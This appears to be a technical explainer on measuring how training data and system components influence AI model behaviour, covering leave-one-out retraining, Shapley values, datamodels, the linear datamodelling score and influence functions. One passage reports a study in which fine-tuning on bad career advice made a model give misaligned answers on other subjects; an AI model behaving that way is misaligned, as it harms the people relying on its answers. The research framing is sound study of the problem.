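# Measuring how much training data and components influence AI model behaviour

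## What it means for data or a component to influence a model

An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data and on the software around it. Measuring influence means finding out how much one behaviour depends on one item, which may be a single document among billions, a whole dataset, or a component such as a search tool. The measurement is based on a comparison between the system and the same system with the item removed, added or altered. Training data attribution scores training examples by their influence on a chosen output. In ablation, researchers actually remove or disable any kind of item and measure what changes.

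Before modern AI, statisticians were already measuring the influence of single data points by deleting one from a regression and refitting the regression without it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to work from 1982. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dates the recent surge of interest from 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into deep learning. These functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example.

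The most direct use of influence scores is debugging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained an image classifier on pictures that included some deliberately wrong labels, scored every picture by its estimated harm to correct predictions, removed the worst tenth and retrained. With their best scoring method, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points, whereas removing a random tenth lowered it. These scores can also help a developer choose which data to train on, or decide how much to pay the people who supplied it. Suppliers who are paid this way have a reason to inflate their scores. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites an attack that raises the influence score of chosen examples in a simple classifier, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have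 rarely considered participants who manipulate their scores. Finally, when a model behaves in an unwanted way, its developer wants to know which data or training signal caused the behaviour.

### How training turns data into a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a formula called the loss gives a number that is higher the worse the model's prediction is. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss, using the gradient, which describes how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each parameter changes.

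A toy model with one parameter, $\theta$, shows how training works. Its prediction is always $\theta$. The training examples are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on an example $y$ is $(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 5$. Training approaches this value in steps. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient of the average loss is $2(0-5) = -10$, so the loss falls as $\theta$ rises. If each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from $\theta$, then $\theta$ goes to 1, then to 1.8, and so on towards 5. Training a language model works the same way, except that billions of parameters change at once and each step uses only a small batch of examples. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches are usually random.

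Developers train models in stages. They first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of general text, then fine-tune it on much smaller, chosen sets of examples that shape how it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters whose data and code are all public. The developers pretrained these models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal scores them.

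The largest of these runs took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost 2.75 million dollars. Testing a hundred documents by leaving each one out in turn and repeating the whole run would take about 15 years on that cluster and cost 275 million dollars. Most methods for estimating influence exist because repeated retraining takes so much time and money.

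### Influence as a counterfactual

The definition itself is short. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, attach a weight $w_i$ to each training example. A weight of 1 means the example counts normally, 0 means it is left out, and 2 means its loss counts double. The learning algorithm $A$ takes the list of weights $w$ and produces a trained model $A(w)$. A measurement $\phi$ then turns that model into a single number, the measured behaviour, such as the loss on one test question. The whole chain is

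$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)),$$

and influence is how far $f$ moves when a weight moves. It is a counterfactual quantity, because it compares the model that exists with one that would have existed under different data.

In the toy model, suppose the right answer to the test question is 4. The trained model predicts 5, so its test loss is $(5-4)^2 = 1$. The table shows how four changes to the training example 9 affect that loss.

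| Change to the example 9 | New $\theta$ | Test loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it (weight 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add a second copy (weight 2) | 6 | 4 | +3 |
| Raise its weight by 0.01 | 5.013 | 1.027 | +0.027 |
| Replace it with a 6 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Removal leaves the loss unchanged only because the prediction moves from 1 above the right answer to 1 below it. Measuring the prediction instead would show a drop of 2.

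The definition also applies to items smaller or larger than a single example. Deng and colleagues list studies that score single tokens, groups of examples and entire domains of text. To remove a dataset, one sets the weights of all its examples to zero together. The effect may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each example separately. If a fact appears only in two identical documents, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both erases the fact.

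A component is any part of an AI system other than its training examples: a library, a base model, a tool, a memory module. For components, the weight is either on or off, and $A$ is whatever assembles the system from the parts left on. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to data and attribution to components are one problem with shared techniques. They mean internal components such as neurons and layers, but the reasoning also applies to software. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies it to an agent, a language model that software equips to act in steps, by running all 32 on-off combinations of five parts. The Shapley value averages each part's effect over these combinations. By this measure, tool use raised the share of correct answers on a question-answering benchmark by 17.7 percentage points, and a planning module lowered it by 2.9. Testing the agent with a part disabled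 only requires rerunning it, which takes far less compute than retraining. Some parts can't usefully be disabled, such as the base model, without which an agent does nothing, so the only informative change is to swap in a different one.

### Three choices that fix the question

We can say how much a piece of training data or a component matters only after we choose what to measure, what to change, and which model we are asking about.

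Whether a method finds influential training data can depend on which model behaviour is measured. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on science questions in which some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that did not match the question. Using the same model and training data throughout, they ranked the examples by estimated influence on different measures of behaviour and scored how well each ranking placed the corrupted examples first, with 1 being perfect. The rankings scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong-answer examples when the measure was the model's preference for a particular answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, with one method scoring 0.596 using that loss and 0.242 using an answer-based measure.

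The measured behaviour can also be a trait, such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it give harmful answers on other subjects too. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, asked it 44 questions ten times each, and had another model judge the answers. About 45% were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the training data barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They retrained twelve times for each removal, with different random starting values and data orders, so the differences are unlikely to be luck.

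Their experiments also show that measured influence depends heavily on what one changes. Removing a random fifth of the bad advice had almost no effect, yet fine-tuning on only a random twentieth of it produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Both results hold because the examples are largely interchangeable, so a few are enough to produce the effect and removing some changes little.

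Even removal and reweighting, which sound like versions of the same operation, can rank examples differently. In the toy model, removing the 2 raises the test loss by 5.25, removing the 4 raises it by 1.25, and removing the 9 leaves it unchanged. Under a slight change of weight, the 9 has the largest effect of the three. Li and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a simple classifier of clothing pictures, which they chose because its best parameters can be computed accurately. They computed the exact effects of removing each example and of giving it extra weight, and the two rankings differed, so approximation error cannot explain the disagreement. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) defines influence by addition, as how the model would change if the dataset held one more copy of the example, so there is no reason to expect its scores to match the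 results of deletion.

A change to software is harder to isolate because switching off a planner, for example, also removes the computation it used. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, computing and chances to repair a mistake can each raise an agent's success. It says an evaluation of a component should state which kind of support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes.

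Then there is the matter of which model. Because of the random starting values and batch order, two training runs on identical data end in different models. A method that predicts behaviour from data alone can therefore predict only the average over runs. Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error into two parts, where $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training runs:

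$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

A better prediction method can reduce the first term but not the second, which is the variation between runs. If half the runs on the same data end with a test loss of 1.8 and half with 2.2, the best possible prediction is 2.0, and its squared error is 0.04 for every run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting values and the batch order, which makes the second term zero and changes the question to one about a particular model. That is the right question for someone investigating a fault in a model already in use, but a developer deciding whether to license a dataset for the next model cares about the average across runs.

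An example can also affect how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, which its average effect doesn't show. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the outcome of training as a distribution of possible models and ask how an example shifts the whole distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point moved the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, so a ranking by average effect would have missed a point that kept the predictions consistent.

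*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) addresses models whose own behaviour shapes their later training data, as happens in reinforcement learning. Removing one item early on changes the data that follow, so a calculation that holds the later data fixed leaves out this part of the item's influence.

### Observing and intervening

All of these definitions involve changing something. Counting how often people or programs use an item changes nothing, and an item can be used often yet have no effect. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that more than 2,500 of New York's 3,250 pedestrian walk buttons did nothing. The city had disconnected most of them by the late 1980s, after computers took over the timing of the lights, but people kept pressing them. Road crews had removed about 500 others during rebuilding work, and pedestrians there still got a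 walk signal. At the roughly 750 crossings with working buttons, the walk signal came only if someone pressed the button or a car tripped a sensor. Counting presses would not distinguish the working buttons from those that did nothing.

Frontal air bags, by contrast, would rank near the bottom of any list of car parts ordered by use, because most drivers never set one off. Yet NHTSA, the US road safety agency, credits them with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years. Comparable usage counts in AI include a library's downloads and the share of inputs that a model routes to one of its subnetworks.

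Counts are still a good place to start. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models kept using goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. These counts linked the habit to the personality but didn't show whether its written instructions or its training was responsible. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

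OpenAI had only observed until March 2026, when it intervened by withdrawing the personality. Goblin mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models in use at the time, which shows what the personality was contributing to live traffic. The drop did not settle what training had done, since GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned goblins more often again. OpenAI had started training that model before it found the cause. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Its explanation is plausible and fits the counts, but OpenAI gives no figures comparing models trained with and without the reward, which would measure the reward's influence.

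## Measuring influence by retraining without some of the data

The most direct way to measure an item's influence is to train a second model without it and compare the two. If $D$ is the full training set and $v(S)$ is the measured behaviour of a model trained on a subset $S$, then the leave-one-out effect of item $i$ is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Scoring $n$ items this way takes at least $n+1$ training runs, one on all the data and one for each item left out. A developer with a few data suppliers and a small model can do this. But even exact leave-one-out effects can mislead when items duplicate each other.

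Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data from three sources. Sources A and B hold identical data, and either one alone raises accuracy by 60 points over guessing. Source C covers different cases and adds 20 points whatever else is in the training set, so all three together add 80. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still supplies the same data. The leave-one-out effects are 0 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C, which sum to 20 even though the three sources together add 80 points. A developer who dropped both A and B because each had an effect of zero would lose 60 points.

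### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with duplicates by averaging how much a source adds over every order in which the sources could join the training set. Three sources can join in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 60 points each time. In the other three, B is already there and A adds nothing, so A's average is 30. B's average is also 30, and C always adds 20. The three values sum to the full 80 points.

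Written over subsets instead of orders, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the subsets that have the same size as $S$ and leave out $i$. So the formula averages the gain from adding $i$ over the subsets of each size, then averages those results across sizes. Adding A to an empty training set gains 60. Adding it to one other source gains 0 if that source is B and 60 if it is C, for an average of 30. Adding it to both B and C gains 0. The average of 60, 30 and 0 is again 30.

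Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this formula to training data under the name Data Shapley. They wanted a fair way to pay people, such as patients, for their data, and set out three conditions. An item that never changes performance should get a value of zero. Two items that contribute equally to every subset should get equal values. If performance is a sum of separate scores, such as one for each test question, an item's value should be the sum of its values for those scores. The Shapley value is the only formula that meets these conditions and gives values that add up to the performance of the whole set.

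The exact calculation takes too much computation, because it requires training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets and measuring its performance. Three sources have 8 subsets and twenty have about a million. For 50,000 training examples, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by sampling. They add the items one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording the gain in performance. They repeat this with new random orders and average each item's gains. Gains usually shrink as the training set grows, so they stop adding items once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full set, and count the remaining gains as zero.

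They tested the estimates on three datasets with some wrong labels, inspecting the examples in order from lowest value to highest. This found the wrong labels sooner than ranking by leave-one-out effects, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. They also valued the records of 1,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health database, for predicting breast and skin cancer. Removing the lowest-valued people and retraining improved the predictions. When they valued whole health centres for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value. They suggest this is because age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full data, but in Nottingham the people who later received a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't.

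A fair division of credit is not necessarily a good guide to which data to keep, though many researchers have used it as one. If the developer in the example can keep only two sources and picks the two with the highest Shapley values, it will keep A and B, which together give 60 points, while A and C would give 80.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this problem is general. Describing the performance of every non-empty subset of $n$ data points takes $2^n - 1$ numbers. The Shapley calculation reduces these to $n$, so very different patterns of performance can produce the same values. For any list of Shapley values and any two candidate training sets, the values are compatible with the first set being at least as good and with the second being better. Without some assumption about how the data combine, a rule that uses only the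 values can't guarantee better results than guessing. The proof extends to leave-one-out effects.

The result concerns the worst case, and Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which the method works. If a dataset mixes good and bad examples, and swapping a bad one for a good one never hurts, then picking the examples with the highest Shapley values recovers the good ones. Their experiments with a simple classifier fit this account. On clean datasets, choosing by Shapley value did about as well as the average random choice and much worse than the best of 50,000 random choices. After they flipped a large share of the labels, it matched or beat the best random choice. Data Shapley seems to work well for finding mislabelled data, as in Ghorbani and Zou's tests, but poorly for choosing among examples that are all sound.

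### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each run gives information about only one example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to make every run count for every example. They wanted to know which training pictures an image classifier memorises, and they defined memorisation as the influence of a picture on the model's answer for that same picture:

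$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training on } D] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training on } D \setminus \{i\}].$$

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. Replacing the picture being classified with a test picture $j$ gives the influence of $i$ on $j$. Estimating such a probability to within about 0.1 takes about a hundred training runs, so estimating it separately for each of 50,000 examples would take about five million runs.

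Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Out of 4,000 such models, about 2,800 are trained on any given picture and about 1,200 are not. If 95% of the models trained on a picture classify it correctly and only 40% of the others do, its estimated memorisation is 0.55. The same 4,000 models can be used for every training picture and every test picture, and the number of models needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the dataset.

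They trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on the larger ImageNet collection. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so the memorised pictures were more useful than average. Many were unusual examples of their class, but others were mislabelled or ambiguous.

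Removing the data also supported the influence scores. In CIFAR-100, the researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture strongly affected a test picture. Retraining without the training pictures from these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures from 72% to 45%, and accuracy on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 pictures. Most of them depended strongly on only one training picture, and the pairs with the highest scores were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

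Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method, in which they trained the full network once and then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720 but identified only 38 pictures with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Most of the memorisation was already in the earlier layers, which had been trained on all the data.

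The size of the random subsets affects how much credit redundant data gets. Suppose each training set includes each of the three sources independently with probability $p$. A adds 60 points only when B is absent, so its average effect is $60(1-p)$. This average is 30 when $p$ is 0.5 and 18 when $p$ is 0.7. It falls toward 0 as $p$ approaches 1, where the method becomes leave-one-out.

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern for images. For a test image of a plane against a blue sky, a large training subset nearly always contains enough similar planes that no single one seems to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, which lets the method divide the group's effect among its members. For an unusual image that depends on only a few training examples, larger subsets work better for identifying those examples.

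A datamodel takes the random-subset approach further by predicting the result of training on any subset. It ignores what the examples contain and uses only the list of which ones were included. For one test picture, the prediction is

$$\hat f(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight for training example $i$. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained many models on random subsets, recorded each model's output on the test picture, and fitted the formula to these results by linear regression. The output was the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on few training examples. The penalty mattered a great deal: without it, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new results worse than a well-tuned fit to 10,000.

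Their main experiment used 300,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained about four million models in total, across all subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images. This was possible only because a small image classifier took 17 seconds to train on one processor.

On new random halves of the data, the predicted outputs had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of retrained models. This was an easy test because the regression had been fitted to subsets of the same kind, so Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures from the full training set, including those with the largest weights, and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite images.

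The researchers also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal makes the model misclassify a given test picture. For about half of the 300 test pictures they tried, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training pictures was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the test pictures. The weights also exposed a fault in the benchmark. Most of the people who compared test pictures with their highest-weighted training pictures judged that about 10% of the test set showed the same scene as a training picture.

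It is still unclear why a sum of separate weights describes neural network training so well. Such a sum can't describe redundancy exactly. The best linear formula for random subsets that include each of the three sources half the time has a constant of 15 and weights of 30, 30 and 20. It predicts 95 points for the full set, which actually scores 80, and a 30-point drop from removing A, which actually causes no drop. In CIFAR-10 such errors were evidently small for the removals the researchers tried, but the same kind of formula could fail badly on a dataset full of exact copies.

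### The linear datamodelling score

Retraining on random subsets also provides a way to grade cheaper methods. The standard grade is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). To compute it for one test example, a researcher

1. draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data;
2. trains a model on each subset and records its output $f(S_j)$ on the test example;
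3. predicts each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset; and
4. computes the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the real outputs.

*dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for data attribution, gives the formal definition, which amounts to

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

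A score of 1 means the method ranks the retrained models correctly, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 means it is the reverse of the correct one.

For example, four training examples might have attribution scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, and we might retrain the model on four of the six possible pairs.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
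|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 7.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 5.0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. With no ties, the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2 / (4 \times (4^2 - 1)) = 0.8$. Researchers usually average this correlation over many test examples.

Because the LDS uses only ranks, it doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size. Doubling every attribution score leaves the LDS unchanged. The LDS also depends on the size of the subsets, which can reverse a comparison between methods. Training on A, B or C alone gives 60, 60 or 20 points. The Shapley values of 30, 30 and 20 rank these sets correctly, for an LDS of 1, while the leave-one-out effects of 0, 0 and 20 have an LDS of −1. Training on A and B together gives 60 points, and either pair that includes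 C gives 80. For these pairs, the leave-one-out effects have an LDS of 1 and the Shapley values have an LDS of −1. An LDS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the data each subset kept.

The LDS remains in use, but the retraining it requires limits it to fairly small models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) tested ways of compressing the data needed for influence estimates. They computed the LDS for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but judged that retraining models of 1 to 32 billion parameters would take too much computation. For those models, they instead measured how closely each compressed method reproduced the rankings of an established uncompressed one. On GPT-2, the methods that agreed more closely with the uncompressed method also tended to have a higher LDS, with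 a rank correlation of 0.95 for agreement on the top-ranked examples and 0.84 for the whole ranking. This supports using agreement in place of the LDS, but only at GPT-2's size, and a method that matched the uncompressed one perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

### Separating influence from training noise

All of these measurements also include the variation between training runs, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the irreducible error. Researchers can estimate it by training repeatedly on one fixed subset. Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 models on each subset they used to check their datamodels. Their correlation of 0.99 is with the average of those models, and the correlation with any single model would be lower.

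Noise also limits how high the LDS can be. Suppose the choice of subset and the randomness of training contribute equally to the variance in a model's output. A perfect prediction of each subset's average output would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the outputs of single models. Training five models on each subset and averaging their outputs would raise this to about 0.91. The effect on rank correlation is similar, so a low LDS may be due to too few training runs, a poor attribution method, or both.

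Random variation between training runs obscures leave-one-out effects most, because removing one example among many thousands usually changes very little. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. If removing a training picture makes the model fail on exactly one more test picture, accuracy falls by 0.01 points. Measuring that drop with a standard error half its size would take about 6,300 runs with the picture and another 6,300 without it. Measuring a narrower behaviour takes far fewer runs. If the chance of classifying that one test picture correctly falls from 90% to 40%, a few dozen runs will show it.

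Using many models reduces the noise but does not remove it. Feldman and Zhang selected their high-influence pairs twice, each time from a separate batch of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models. The two batches produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that noise can explain the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, which researchers had taken as evidence that influence functions fail on neural networks. They reason that removing one example barely shifts the range of models that training could produce, so a handful of runs is too few to detect the change. In their own comparison, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of leave-one-out results well.

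Written as a formula, their distributional definition of influence is

$$\text{DistInf}(i) = \Delta\big(P_D,\ P_{D \setminus \{i\}}\big),$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the measured behaviour over training runs on $D$, and $\Delta$ is a chosen way of comparing distributions. It can be the difference in their means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other. The usual LDS tests only the ranking by means.

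Suppose that when a certain example is in the training set, half the training runs end with a test loss of 1.9 and half with 2.1. Without the example, half end with 1.0 and half with 3.0. The mean is 2.0 in both cases, so the example has zero influence on the mean. But removing it raises the variance from 0.01 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of test loss is 0.9. A developer who needs consistent results would want to keep the example.

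*f-INE* (2025) also defines influence through distributions, after finding that the scores from existing methods change with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. It treats influence as a hypothesis test, in which an example's influence is how well one can tell the distribution with it from the distribution without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the distributional approach on MNIST to estimate which training pictures to remove so that a measured output would vary less from run to run. When they retrained without those pictures, the variance fell. A ranking by change in the mean would have picked different pictures.

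## Influence functions: estimating an example's effect without retraining

An influence function estimates a training example's effect from a single trained model, without retraining. It calculates the rate at which the model's parameters would change if the example were given slightly more or less weight in training, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

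Statisticians developed the idea for much smaller problems. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used what is essentially a derivative to study how an estimate responds to small changes in the data. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, and giving slightly more weight to a value $y$ moves the mean at a rate of $y - 4$. That rate has no limit, so a single extreme value can move the mean by any amount. R. Dennis Cook's deletion diagnostics, which date from 1977, had the more practical aim of finding the observations whose removal would change a regression most. Some statisticians tried to base such diagnostics on Hampel's curve, but Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for that purpose.

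In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the method at a much larger scale than early statistical studies, one of which had 24 observations and 10 parameters. They used it on a classifier with 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters, and also tried it on neural networks.

### Deriving the formula

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimises

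$$R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

instead. Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. Koh and Liang's derivation finds where the minimum moves when $\epsilon$ is small.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. Call the movement $\Delta = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at $\hat\theta$, and after a small movement it is about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The gradient of $z$ changes too, but multiplying that change by $\epsilon$ makes it small enough to ignore. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$.
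3. Solving for the movement gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.

A small movement changes the test loss by the gradient of that loss times the movement. With $\epsilon = -1/n$, the estimated change in test loss from removing $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training example's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. The push is strong for an example the model fits badly and close to zero for one it fits well. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the parameters. This change is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in those where it curves sharply and the other examples hold the parameters in place. The test gradient then gives the effect of this change on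 the test loss.

Koh and Liang tested whether the Hessian was necessary, using a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label harmful. Many of the harmful images actually had the same label as the test image.

A positive result means that removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helping. Some published formulas use the opposite sign, so helpful examples get negative scores. These include the leave-one-out effect and Koh and Liang's main formula, which gives the effect of adding weight to the example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the sign for removal, so helpful examples get positive scores, and they point out the difference.

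In one test, Koh and Liang used influence scores to find the training examples behind a model's errors. They trained the model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had first removed all but four children from the data, and three of those four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. The reason was hard to see from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers scored each training patient's influence on the prediction for one wrongly classified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

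### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates a single number $\theta$ by minimising half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The estimate is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the value 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the predicted change from removing it is $\frac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

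The prediction is much better for small changes of weight, as the table shows.

| Change to the value 10 | Predicted change in estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its weight from 0.25 to 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.061 |
| Lower its weight from 0.25 to 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.667 |
| Remove it | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Add a second copy | +1.50 | +1.20 |

The formula uses the curvature of the full training loss, to which each of the four values contributes a quarter. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature. With less curvature, the estimate moves further, changing by $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$ instead of the predicted $-1.5$. Adding a second 10 increases the curvature, so the estimate moves less than predicted. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 values, the predicted change from removing one would be only 0.1% too small.

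Suppose the test value is 1. The test loss falls from $\frac{1}{2}(4-1)^2 = 4.5$ to $\frac{1}{2}(2-1)^2 = 0.5$, a change of −4. The test gradient is $4 - 1 = 3$, so the formula predicts $3 \times (-1.5) = -4.5$. This is close to the true change because two errors partly cancel. With the correct movement of −2, a linear approximation would predict a change of −6, which is too large because the test loss flattens as the estimate approaches 1. The formula also underestimates the movement, which reduces the predicted change to −4.5.

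### What the formula assumes

The derivation holds only at a true minimum of the average training loss, where the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop training a neural network before reaching one, to save computation or to keep the network from fitting the quirks of its training data. If they remove an example and resume training, the parameters move partly because the example is gone and partly because training had not finished.

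The derivation also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around that minimum. A neural network with more parameters than training examples usually has many equally good minima, and its loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The inverse Hessian does not exist if any direction is completely flat. If a direction is nearly flat, the formula predicts very large movements. For example, a push of 1 against a curvature of 0.001 gives a movement of 1,000.

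The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the movement of 1,000 drops to about 91, while a movement in a direction with curvature 10 hardly changes. Koh and Liang used this value on an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing an image and continuing to train the existing model, not by retraining from scratch.

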